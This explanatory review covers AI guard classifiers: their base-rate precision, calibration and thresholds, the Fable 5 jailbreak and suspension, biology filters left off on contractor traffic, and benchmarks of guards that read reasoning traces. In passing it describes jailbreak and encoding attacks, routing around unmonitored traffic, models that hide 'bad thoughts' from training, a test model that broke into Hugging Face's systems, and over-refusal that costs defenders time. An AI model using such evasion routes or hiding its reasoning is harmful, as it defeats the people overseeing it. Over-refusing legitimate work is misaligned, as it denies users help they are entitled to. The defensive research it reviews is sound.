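If 100 exchanges per million are harmful, catching all of them would raise precision only to about 9%. Halving the false positive rate would raise it to 15%. For half of its flags to be correct, the guard could flag only about one harmless exchange in 11,000.

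Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If the product sends flagged requests to a weaker model, about 1,000 harmless exchanges in a million get a worse answer, which many companies would accept. The same errors would be intolerable if the product suspended accounts automatically. A second check that confirms 90% of the correct flags and wrongly confirms 5% of the false ones would leave 81 correct flags and 50 false ones. Precision would rise to 62%, but the system would miss 19 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

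Standard benchmarks are too small to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, and a guard that wrongly flags 1.2% of such prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A 1.2% rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms in a million harmless exchanges. The rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower because ordinary prompts are easier than XSTest's, but a developer has to measure it on a large sample of that traffic.

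Hu gives a formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake:

cost = (1 − π) × false positive rate + π × λ × false negative rate

Here λ is how many times worse a missed harmful item is than a false alarm. On Robust-in, Llama Guard 4 flagged 24% of safe items and missed 16% of unsafe ones, while Nemotron flagged 7% and missed 39%. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful and these error rates held, Llama Guard 4 would be the better choice only if λ was above about 7,400. A miss that helps someone build a biological weapon could easily be that much worse than a false alarm, but a missed insult isn't. Companies therefore have good reason to use separate classifiers, with separate thresholds, for different harms.

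### Calibration and setting a threshold

A guard is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among all the texts to which it gives an 80% probability of being unsafe, about 80% should be unsafe. Hu measures the mismatch with expected calibration error, which sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ ÷ *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

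*N* is the total number of verdicts and *n*ᵦ is the number in group *b*. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 40 with 70% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. Hu's dedicated guards had an average calibration error of 0.13 on data that didn't overlap with their training data, and the general-purpose models averaged 0.205.

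The general-purpose models were all overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the gap between the scores for the two possible verdicts by a number *T*. A gap of 6 normally gives a probability of about 99.8%, but with *T* = 3 the gap becomes 2 and the probability 88%. Hu chose *T* for each model using half the items and tested it on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

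Temperature scaling doesn't change which verdict is more likely or the order of the scores, so it can't make a guard better at telling harmful text from harmless text. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest calibration error of the models that Hu ranked, but it missed 54% of harmful items.

The order of a model's confidence scores matters when a company wants people to review uncertain cases. Hu removed the half of the items on which each model was least confident and measured the error rate on the rest. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong. No large service could have people read half its traffic, so the gain would be smaller in practice.

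Calibration on a benchmark also doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. If half the benchmark items are harmful and a guard's scores are perfectly calibrated there, a score of 90% means that harmful texts are nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful in ordinary traffic, and the harmful and harmless texts resemble those in the benchmark, the odds that a text with this score is harmful are 9 to 9,999, a probability of less than 0.1%. A developer who blocks everything above 90% because a 90% score sounds nearly certain would mostly be blocking harmless requests.

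A safer way to set the threshold is to start with how many false alarms are acceptable. The developer runs the guard on a large sample of ordinary traffic, say 100,000 exchanges, and sorts them by score. To flag 0.1%, the developer sets the threshold just below the 100th-highest score. Almost all of the sample is harmless, so this share is close to the false positive rate. Some of the 100 flagged exchanges may be harmful, and a person can read them to check.

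The developer then runs the guard on a separate set of harmful exchanges to measure recall at that threshold. If recall is too low, the developer must accept more false alarms or build a better guard. The sample should also match the product's traffic. A coding assistant will get many more harmless questions about software vulnerabilities than a general chatbot, and a threshold set on the chatbot's traffic could block far too many of them. The developer has to repeat the measurement as the traffic changes.

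### The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5

The consequences of a guard's mistakes became a public issue in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. To make Fable 5 safe enough for everyone else, Anthropic relied heavily on separate classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and outputs.

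Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that these classifiers, like the one for biology, had a much wider safety margin than in any earlier launch. Anthropic expected the false positives to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic had to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. It couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

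Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. Anthropic still worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that users would be told when a flagged request had gone to Opus 4.8 instead.

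The new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". But the 99% figure covers only the Amazon technique, which the company had trained the classifier to catch, and doesn't measure recall on unreported attacks. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the extra false alarms against the attacks blocked.

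If weaker models could do the same work, blocking it on Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. The new classifier's main benefit may have been helping to get the model back on sale. A wide margin may still help security, because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary may reach only harmless material. But that margin also blocks legitimate programming work every day.

Anthropic later published a draft scale that rates the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall. The Amazon technique would presumably score 0, or close to it, based on Anthropic's account. A scale like this could help prevent major suspensions over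 minor bypasses, if governments agree to use it and someone other than the developer can check the scores.

### What security professionals lose

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), who writes for Cisco's security research group Talos, complains that models refuse to untangle disguised malware or explain a working exploit for defenders, who then lose time doing the work by hand. Attackers can avoid the problem by using open models with fewer restrictions. Cisco sells security products, but its customers do need this kind of help.

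The main example of a refusal delaying security work comes from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. When staff investigated, their usual cloud model refused the forensic work, and switching to the open model GLM-5.2 delayed them. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. This is one case, and Bianco doesn't identify the model that refused, so it can't show how often Fable 5's classifiers interfere with such work.

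Anthropic had already answered much of this complaint in its posts about Fable 5's return. It acknowledged the frustration, promised to reduce false positives and described four categories of cybersecurity work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
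| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, reverse engineering malware | Allow, apart from mistakes within the safety margin |

Bianco's two examples probably belong in different categories. Untangling malware is a form of reverse engineering, so blocking it would be a false positive under Anthropic's rules. A better classifier could fix that. Explaining a working exploit may come closer to exploit development, which Anthropic means to block even though security professionals do it every day. Allowing this work would require a different policy or a reliable way to identify trusted users.

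A published false positive rate could leave out the second kind of block. If Anthropic's policy is to block penetration testing, a test based on that policy counts the block as correct, no matter who made the request. Security companies would have to measure how much legitimate work Fable 5 refuses, as Bianco advises.

Bianco also argues that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders no longer get much in return for accepting restrictions. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the Amazon results supports this for routine vulnerability work. For the hardest work, though, Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If that is true, restrictions on Fable 5 still keep valuable capabilities from attackers, but also from defenders without access to Mythos 5.

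### Traffic that the classifiers never checked

A classifier that does well on every test still gives no protection if it isn't turned on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

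The cause was a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged exchanges. The safety team therefore had no record that could have alerted it. Outside vendors screened the contractors, and many vendors had no process that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

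Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

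Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably didn't increase real-world risk. The review is reassuring, but staff read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they wouldn't have seen any misuse it missed. Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere. It has since raised its February assessment of the risk from "very low" to "low" because that assessment hadn't considered the feedback platforms.

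In a separate incident, some contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

Coverage limits the recall of the whole system. If a guard catches 90% of harmful exchanges but checks only 80% of the traffic, the system catches 72%, assuming harm is spread evenly. An attacker who knows about the gap will send harmful requests through the unchecked part, where recall is zero. thezvi (2026) similarly argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them. Companies therefore need to test whether the guard runs on every route to the model. One simple way is to send known harmful prompts through each route and check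 that each one is blocked and logged.

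## Unsafe reasoning behind safe answers

A guard that screens only prompts and final answers leaves the reasoning trace unchecked, and a model can write harmful details there before it refuses. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a safety assessment of DeepSeek-R1, includes an example in which a user asks how to break into the United Nations' computer networks. In its trace, the model discusses phishing emails and then suggests compromising a supplier that already has access. It notes that the request is illegal only after that, and its final answer is a one-sentence refusal.

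Those ideas are well known, so an attacker would learn little from them, but other traces go further. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the open model GLM-Z1-9B handled a question about poisoning someone's food. In its trace, the model worked through dosage and ways to mask the taste and avoid detection. It then refused in its answer and suggested calling a crisis hotline.

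Zhou and colleagues also describe a milder pattern, in which the model identifies the danger early and looks for a safe way to help. When a user asked how to reword articles to get past plagiarism checkers, the model turned to honest paraphrasing in its trace, mentioning some relevant techniques but not solving the user's problem. Zhou and colleagues still count this trace as less safe than the answer, so not every "unsafe" trace in these studies contains something a criminal could use.

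Some leaks are harmful only in context. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open reasoning model, describes a test in which the model must keep a password secret unless the user already knows it. The model sometimes wrote the real password in its trace while checking the user's guess. A guard with an ordinary list of harm categories would probably miss this, because a password looks like any other word.

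### Who can read the trace

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read everything it writes. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, put their reasoning in a channel called "analysis" and their answer in one called "final", and the developer's software determines which channels users see. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns developers not to show users the reasoning without first filtering, moderating or summarizing it, because it can contain language that doesn't reflect OpenAI's safety policies.

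Companies that run their own models can choose whether to show users the models' reasoning traces. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *SafeChain* that, in early 2025, DeepSeek-R1 displayed its traces and OpenAI's o-series hid them. If only the developer can read a trace, harmful text in it doesn't reach the user. But Li and colleagues note that software may also log traces or pass them to other tools, where more people and programs can access them.

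A trace guard is most useful in a product that shows raw traces. It does little to stop people who run an open model themselves, because they can leave the guard out. They can also download a copy with its refusals removed and get a complete harmful answer, which is more useful to them than fragments from a trace. In a product that hides its traces, a flag on the trace is mainly a warning that the answer may be harmful too.

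Developers could instead train the model to write safer traces. *Beyond Safe Answers* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three open reasoning models by scoring the trace and the answer separately, and reports fewer unsafe examples of both. OpenAI deliberately did not train gpt-oss to write safer traces, after its earlier research found that a model penalized for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave. If that risk is real, developers have a good reason to leave traces out of safety training and use a separate guard to filter what users see.

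### How often the trace and the answer disagree

Jiang and colleagues made one of the first measurements. They gave seven DeepSeek-R1 models the harmful requests in StrongReject and the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, split each response into trace and answer, and had Llama Guard judge the two parts. Yun and colleagues later ran a similar test on one small R1 model with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of responses in each group:

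| | Seven R1 models, StrongReject | Seven R1 models, WildJailbreak | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% | 21.4% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% | 52.1% |

On StrongReject, about 35% of the safe answers from the seven models followed an unsafe trace (22.4 of 63.5). For the small model, the share was 54%. These figures come from harmful prompts and models with weak safety training, so the rate in ordinary use of a well-trained model should be far lower.

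The table also suggests that a trace gives early warning of a bad answer. Unsafe traces preceded 95% of the unsafe answers in the first column and 85% in the second. A guard that caught every unsafe trace could have stopped most of the harmful answers before the model wrote them, but it would also have stopped many responses that would have ended in a refusal.

Both judges make mistakes on traces. Llama Guard tends to miss harm, so the mismatch figures in the first two columns may be too low. GPT-4o sometimes flags harmless traces, so the figures in the third column may be too high.

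Zhou and colleagues, who also used GPT-4o, found that traces were safe less often than answers in all eight of their comparisons, which covered DeepSeek-R1 and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs. The gap was widest on jailbreak prompts, where 33.2% of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9% of its traces were, so at least 14% of the responses combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer. On requests for help with cyberattacks, 7.4% of answers and 4.8% of traces were safe. R1 rarely refused those requests, so few responses could have combined an unsafe trace with a safe answer.

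Li and colleagues tested 15 models on about 41,000 prompts each. Some were R1 models like those in the earlier studies, and others were newer, such as Gemini-Pro-3.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4.5. Two language models scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles. Traces had a worse average score than answers for all 15 models, but the largest gap, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.028 points.

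That average is hard to interpret. If a trace scores 5 on one principle, its answer scores 1, and they match on the other nineteen, the gap for that response is 0.2. A gap of 0.028 could mean that one response in seven has a gap like this, or that traces are very slightly worse almost everywhere. Li and colleagues say that most responses had low scores and that serious failures were rare.

Li and colleagues also counted serious failures, meaning traces and answers that scored at least 4 on some principle, for three small open models on two sets of about 2,000 prompts. Surprisingly, more answers than traces were unsafe in four of the six comparisons. One model produced 425 unsafe answers and 336 unsafe traces on the same prompts, so at least 89 of its unsafe answers followed a trace that scored below the threshold. In one such case, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B for "recipes" that could exist in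 the video game Half-Life 2. The trace harmlessly sorted ideas into categories, but the answer gave instructions for improvised weapons.

This seems to conflict with the table, where very few unsafe answers follow a safe trace. The higher bar for harm may explain the apparent conflict. A trace that only outlines a harmful answer might score 3, while the answer that fills in the details might score 5. A trace guard could miss harm that appears only in the answer, so a product that screens traces still has to screen answers.

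### Two small tests of guards on traces

The developers of *ReasoningShield*, a guard built for traces, first checked how well existing guards handled them. They took 100 queries from AIR-Bench, a collection of prompts based on government rules and company policies, and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B respond. The recall figures they report imply that 31 of the answers and 46 of the traces were unsafe, so at least 15 unsafe traces came with a safe answer. The same figures show how many each guard caught:

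| Guard | Unsafe answers caught, of 31 | Unsafe traces caught, of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 18 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 21 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 15 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 11 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 2 | 4 |

Most guards caught about as many harmful reasoning traces as harmful answers, although there were 50% more harmful traces to catch. They may have caught mainly the traces that led to a harmful answer and missed those that ended in a refusal, but the totals aren't enough to confirm this.

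Llama Guard 4's recall was 29% on answers and 17% on traces, but the sample is very small, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in four if the guard were equally good at both. GPT-4o's false alarms are stronger evidence of a difference. It wrongly flagged 1 of the 69 safe answers and 14 of the 54 safe traces, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Llama Guard 4 had no false alarms on either, so its only errors were failures to detect harm.

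Yun and colleagues ran an independent check with 100 prompts, a different reasoning model and five human annotators. All six classifiers they tested were less accurate on reasoning traces. Accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for GPT-4o, from 86% to 80% for Llama Guard 3 and from 87% to 77% for WildGuard. It fell the most, from 87% to 63%, for a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing attacks on language models.

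F1 scores fell less in this test. Llama Guard 3's fell by about one point, and the score for OpenAI's moderation service rose by three even though its accuracy fell by five. F1 usually rises with the share of unsafe items, which was presumably higher among the traces, so it can hide a loss of accuracy. Agreement among the annotators was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the classifiers' errors were on items that people also found difficult.

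### TRACE, the largest of these tests

TRACE, which Wu and colleagues published in August 2026, has far more data. Its unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, which covers nine risk categories and ten attack methods, and its safe prompts come from real conversations in WildChat. Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 1% of each category in English and Chinese, for a total of 1,993 prompts.

Four models responded to each prompt: Qwen3-8B, the small Gemma-4-E4B, and a copy of each modified to remove its refusals. The models could have produced 7,972 sets of prompt, trace and answer, but Wu and colleagues dropped those with a missing trace or answer and kept 5,000. About 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers are unsafe.

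The 18 guards had an average F1 of 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on answers and 66.3% on traces. Fourteen of them followed that order. The table shows eight of the guards:

| Guard | Prompts | Answers | Traces | Drop from answers to traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 86.1% | 84.3% | 1.9 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 84.2% | 82.6% | 1.6 |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
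| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 81.4% | 79.6% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 83.6% | 75.7% | 7.9 |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 69.9% | 59.6% | 10.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.5% | 62.9% | 50.7% | 12.2 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 60.5% | 57.9% | 59.0% | −1.1 |

The share of unsafe items is almost the same for traces and answers, so it can't explain the difference between their scores. It may partly explain the higher scores on prompts, because 57% of the prompts are unsafe. A guard with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 82% with the prompts' mix of safe and unsafe items, and 79% with the traces' mix.

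The drop averages about four points but varies widely between guards. Four of the best guards lose only about two points on traces. Qwen3Guard-8B does slightly better than YuFeng-XGuard on prompts but much worse on traces, so a developer can't choose a trace guard from its scores on prompts or answers. ShieldGemma-9B does slightly better on traces than on answers, but it wrongly flags so much safe text that this is little reason to choose it.

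Even the best guard, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.65% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of the safe ones. At those rates, if 100 traces in a million were harmful, it would catch about 86 and raise about 158,000 false alarms. A product that blocked every flagged trace would be unusable at that setting.

### Encoded prompts and missing evidence

One of the ten attacks in S-Eval disguises a request with a simple code, such as Base64 or a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The protected model may be able to decode a request that the guard doesn't recognize. On this part of TRACE, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on traces fell from 84.3% to 38.9%, and PolyGuard-8B's fell from 82.6% to 15.3%. The two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard scored zero because they didn't correctly flag any unsafe traces.

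Both sizes of ShieldGemma got the highest score on encoded traces, 55.5%. They also scored the same as each other on prompts and on answers, which is what would happen if both flagged everything. Encoded prompts are a small part of the benchmark, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall averages, but the drops in score are too large to dismiss.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether guards could identify the passage that made a text unsafe. The test covered only Octopus, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard, because the other guards don't write explanations. The score measures the overlap between the words a guard gives as evidence and the words the annotators quoted. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on all three kinds of text, with 11.7% on prompts, 14.9% on traces and 13.7% on answers.

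Those scores probably make the guards look worse than they are. Suppose the annotators quote 20 words, and a guard writes a 60-word explanation that contains 8 of them. Its score would be 2 × 8 ÷ (20 + 60), or 20%, even if the explanation described the right passage. But some explanations were wrong. In one case Octopus correctly flagged the prompt, trace and answer, yet its explanations failed to identify the harmful passages. Such explanations would be little help to a reviewer who has to check a long trace by hand.

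### How far to trust the labels

Three large language models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5) labelled TRACE by majority vote. Each model had to quote the text that supported its verdict, and if no model in the majority gave an exact quotation, the item went to a person. Human annotators then relabelled 1,000 sets, and their agreement with the benchmark, corrected for chance, was 0.84, which is high for this kind of task.

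The annotators, however, saw the prompt, trace and answer together, while a guard judging a trace was not given the answer. An annotator may judge a trace more leniently after seeing the model refuse, or more strictly after reading a harmful answer. Some of the guards' mistakes may therefore be reasonable judgments of the trace without the answer.

Whether other verdicts count as mistakes depends on the policy. In one example, a jailbreak prompt asks which psychological strategies people might misuse to intimidate others. The trace and the answer discuss guilt trips, peer pressure and fear-mongering in general terms. TRACE labels the prompt, trace and answer unsafe, but YuFeng-XGuard-8B passed all three. The prompt is plainly an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, but a reasonable person could agree with the guard about the trace and the answer.

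The models with their refusals removed also affect what TRACE measures. They supply many openly harmful traces that would be hard to get from well-trained models. But such a model is unlikely to weigh whether to help, so its traces may be easier to judge than those of a model that considers a harmful request and then refuses. Since unsafe traces are only about one percentage point more common than unsafe answers, most of TRACE's unsafe traces may come with unsafe answers. A test made up only of unsafe traces followed by refusals would measure the problem better and might well produce lower scores.

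TRACE may also leave out the longest traces. Wu and colleagues limited each output to 6,000 tokens, and a model still reasoning at that point would have produced no answer. The benchmark excludes sets without an answer.

YuFeng-XGuard may have an advantage because its training data resembles the test. Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) calls S-Eval's data "a key foundation" of the training set and also takes its risk categories from S-Eval. The training set also includes replies from Qwen models, including copies with their refusals removed. Octopus was also trained on S-Eval.

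The similarity probably helps YuFeng-XGuard's overall score, but it doesn't seem to explain the small drop on traces. On the part of TRACE that Gemma models wrote, YuFeng-XGuard's F1 was 85.0% on answers and 83.0% on traces, about the same drop as on the Qwen part. PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard also had small drops, of less than two points, and neither was built around S-Eval, as far as their developers have said.

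### Why traces are harder to judge

The most obvious difficulty in classifying a reasoning trace is its length. If a 4,000-token trace contains 100 tokens of harmful detail, 97.5% of the guard's input is harmless. Harmless text usually makes up much less of a short harmful reply. The guard also has to classify the trace as a whole, so it must determine whether a few harmful sentences are enough to make the entire trace unsafe.

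A trace can also change direction several times. It may contain the start of a harmful plan, then doubts about it, then more of the plan and finally a refusal. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels each sentence by whether it moves the model towards or away from helping with the request. A guard that gives the whole trace a single label can't record these changes, and it will miss the earlier harmful plan if it gives too much weight to the final refusal.

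The opposite mistake is to flag any discussion of harm. A model often has to name a danger to refuse, for instance by noting that a user seems to want a hard-to-detect poison. Such a remark contains alarming words but doesn't help anyone cause harm. GPT-4o's 14 false alarms in the *ReasoningShield* pilot may have come from traces like this. Yun and colleagues suggest that harmful content can also be implicit or scattered through exploratory steps, which would explain why other guards miss it.

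Training is the other likely cause. Most guards learned from prompts and finished replies, in which a refusal is nearly always safe and harmful advice takes the form of clear instructions. *ReasoningShield* attributes the poor results in its pilot to this, and WildGuard's ten-point drop on TRACE fits that explanation. But Qwen3Guard's training data did include reasoning traces, and its largest version still lost about eight points. PolyGuard, which trained on pairs of prompts and responses, lost less than two. The lack of reasoning traces in training therefore can't explain the whole pattern.

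None of these tests separates the causes. Researchers could do that by placing the same harmful passage in traces of different lengths, with and without a refusal at the end, and measuring when each guard stops catching it. If length were the main problem, developers could split traces into shorter pieces. If the refusal caused the misses, it would be better to train the guard on harmful traces that end in a refusal but are still labeled "unsafe".

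## Guard models trained to read reasoning

A developer who wants to screen traces can split them into short pieces for an existing guard or train a new guard on whole traces. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Reasoning Shield*. They cut 200 traces into windows of 100 tokens, had existing guards judge each window, and counted a trace as unsafe if the guard flagged any window. Llama Guard 4's F1 score rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's rose from 63.9% to 85.3%. Their own guard, ReasoningShield, was trained on traces and scored 92.5% when reading each trace whole.

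The gains from splitting traces into windows suggest that length is part of the problem. But flagging a trace because of any one window also makes a guard stricter, and a lower threshold might have produced some of the same gain. Length can't be the whole problem, because existing guards also did badly on traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, half of which had 182 tokens or fewer. These guards caught between 4% and 36% of the unsafe traces of up to 128 tokens. Claude often framed harmful requests as medical or workplace-safety education while still including details that someone could misuse.

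### How ReasoningShield judges a trace

ReasoningShield reads the user's question *Q* and the reasoning trace *C*, but not the final answer. It then chooses the risk level *L* that is most probable given both:

*L̂* = arg max P(*L* | *Q*, *C*)

There are three levels:

| Level | What the trace contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | Nothing that someone could misuse | A user asks for guidance on bulimic practices, and the trace turns to support instead |
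| 0.5, potentially harmful | General or partial information without working details | A remark that building a bomb involves getting explosive materials ready |
| 1, harmful | Details that someone could act on | Step-by-step instructions for making an explosive device |

The guard writes an analysis before it gives the level. It identifies what the user wants, goes through the trace and then assesses the whole. It is instructed not to overlook harmful details that are surrounded by harmless text or followed by a refusal. A developer can treat level 0.5 as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (permissive mode), much like Qwen3Guard's "controversial" level.

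The middle level, 0.5, covers a wide range of traces. In one example, a user asks how to find a chief executive's home address and family details from public data, supposedly to learn about privacy. The trace lists property records, voter registrations and social media before it plans advice on self-protection. The guard gives it 0.5, which seems reasonable. But the guard gives the same score to a trace about why Americans might be hostile to Mexicans and people from the Middle East, which discusses economic competition, political rhetoric and media stereotypes. Li and colleagues count this verdict as correct, and strict mode would flag the trace, though many people would call it ordinary social science.

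### Training on agreed and disputed cases

The training set has 7,000 question-trace pairs. In 5,936 of them, the question comes from the safety datasets AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. The other 1,064 use ordinary instructions, which Li and colleagues added to keep the guard from flagging too much. Four open reasoning models wrote the traces: two versions of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and OpenThinker-7B. About 35% of the traces are harmful, 20% potentially harmful and 45% safe.

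Three general-purpose models (Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B) labelled the traces. Each one examined the question, went through the trace sentence by sentence and then chose a level. All three agreed on 4,358 traces. Most of the other 2,642 received the majority label, and people decided the level when all three models chose different ones. On separate data labelled by experts, the models' combined labels matched the experts' 92.3% of the time.

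The first stage of training is ordinary fine-tuning on the agreed cases. The guard learns to write the analysis and the level that the labelling models produced, and the loss covers the tokens of both.

The disputed cases supply the second stage. Because the labelling models disagreed, each case comes with an analysis that reached the final label and another that didn't. Direct preference optimization, a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, uses both:

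*L* = −ln σ(*f*⁺ − *f*⁻)

Here *f*⁺ is the guard's score for the better analysis, *f*⁻ is its score for the worse one, and σ is the sigmoid function. In the standard version of the method, the score measures how much likelier the guard has become to write that text since this training stage began. Both scores therefore start at 0, which gives a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls to about 0.13 if the better analysis scores 2 higher than the worse one, and rises to about 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Ordinary fine-tuning can't use the worse analysis, even though that analysis shows the guard a mistake that a capable model really made.

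The second stage seems to have helped a lot. The 1-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 86.3% after both stages and 76.8% after fine-tuning alone on the same amount of data. Both stages together took about 22 minutes on eight GPUs.

A written analysis may also matter more for traces than for prompts. When Li and colleagues removed the analysis step from the instructions for Qwen2.5-72B, one of the labelling models, its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 67.5%. But Qwen2.5-72B had no special training for this task, and a trained guard might lose less accuracy without an analysis. Training a version of ReasoningShield on labels alone would have tested this, but Li and colleagues didn't do so.

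### What the results show

These results come from the 2026 revision of the paper, which added traces from commercial models to the test. Three experts labelled all 2,200 test traces. The table gives F1 scores in strict mode for ReasoningShield, two general-purpose models with different instructions, and Llama Guard 4:

| Guard | Open models' traces | Commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| ReasoningShield, 3 billion parameters | 91.8% | 81.4% |
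| ReasoningShield, 1 billion parameters | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with ReasoningShield's instructions | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B with Llama Guard 3's instructions | 80.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o with ReasoningShield's instructions | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o with Llama Guard 3's instructions | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |

ReasoningShield leads GPT-4o by 15.8 points on open models' traces when GPT-4o uses Llama Guard 3's instructions, but by 4 points when GPT-4o uses ReasoningShield's instructions, which describe the policy behind the test's labels. Most of the larger gap therefore comes from the instructions. Part of the 36-point lead over Llama Guard 4 probably also comes from a difference in policy, because Llama Guard 4 applied its own.

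The open models in the test also supplied the training traces, so the commercial models are a better test of how the guard handles unfamiliar reasoning. On the commercial models' responses, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than ReasoningShield, although Li and colleagues write that their guard beat every alternative. ReasoningShield's main achievement is to come close to Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model 24 times its size. On commercial models' responses to questions from BeaverTails, ReasoningShield scored only 64.6%.

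GuardReasoner is a closer comparison for ReasoningShield because its 3-billion-parameter version has the same base model and went through similar training stages. It averaged 80.0% on traces, while ReasoningShield averaged 89.6%. GuardReasoner was trained on about 127,000 examples of prompts and replies, and ReasoningShield on 7,000 traces. ReasoningShield's higher score from far fewer examples supports training on traces, although GuardReasoner also applied a different policy.

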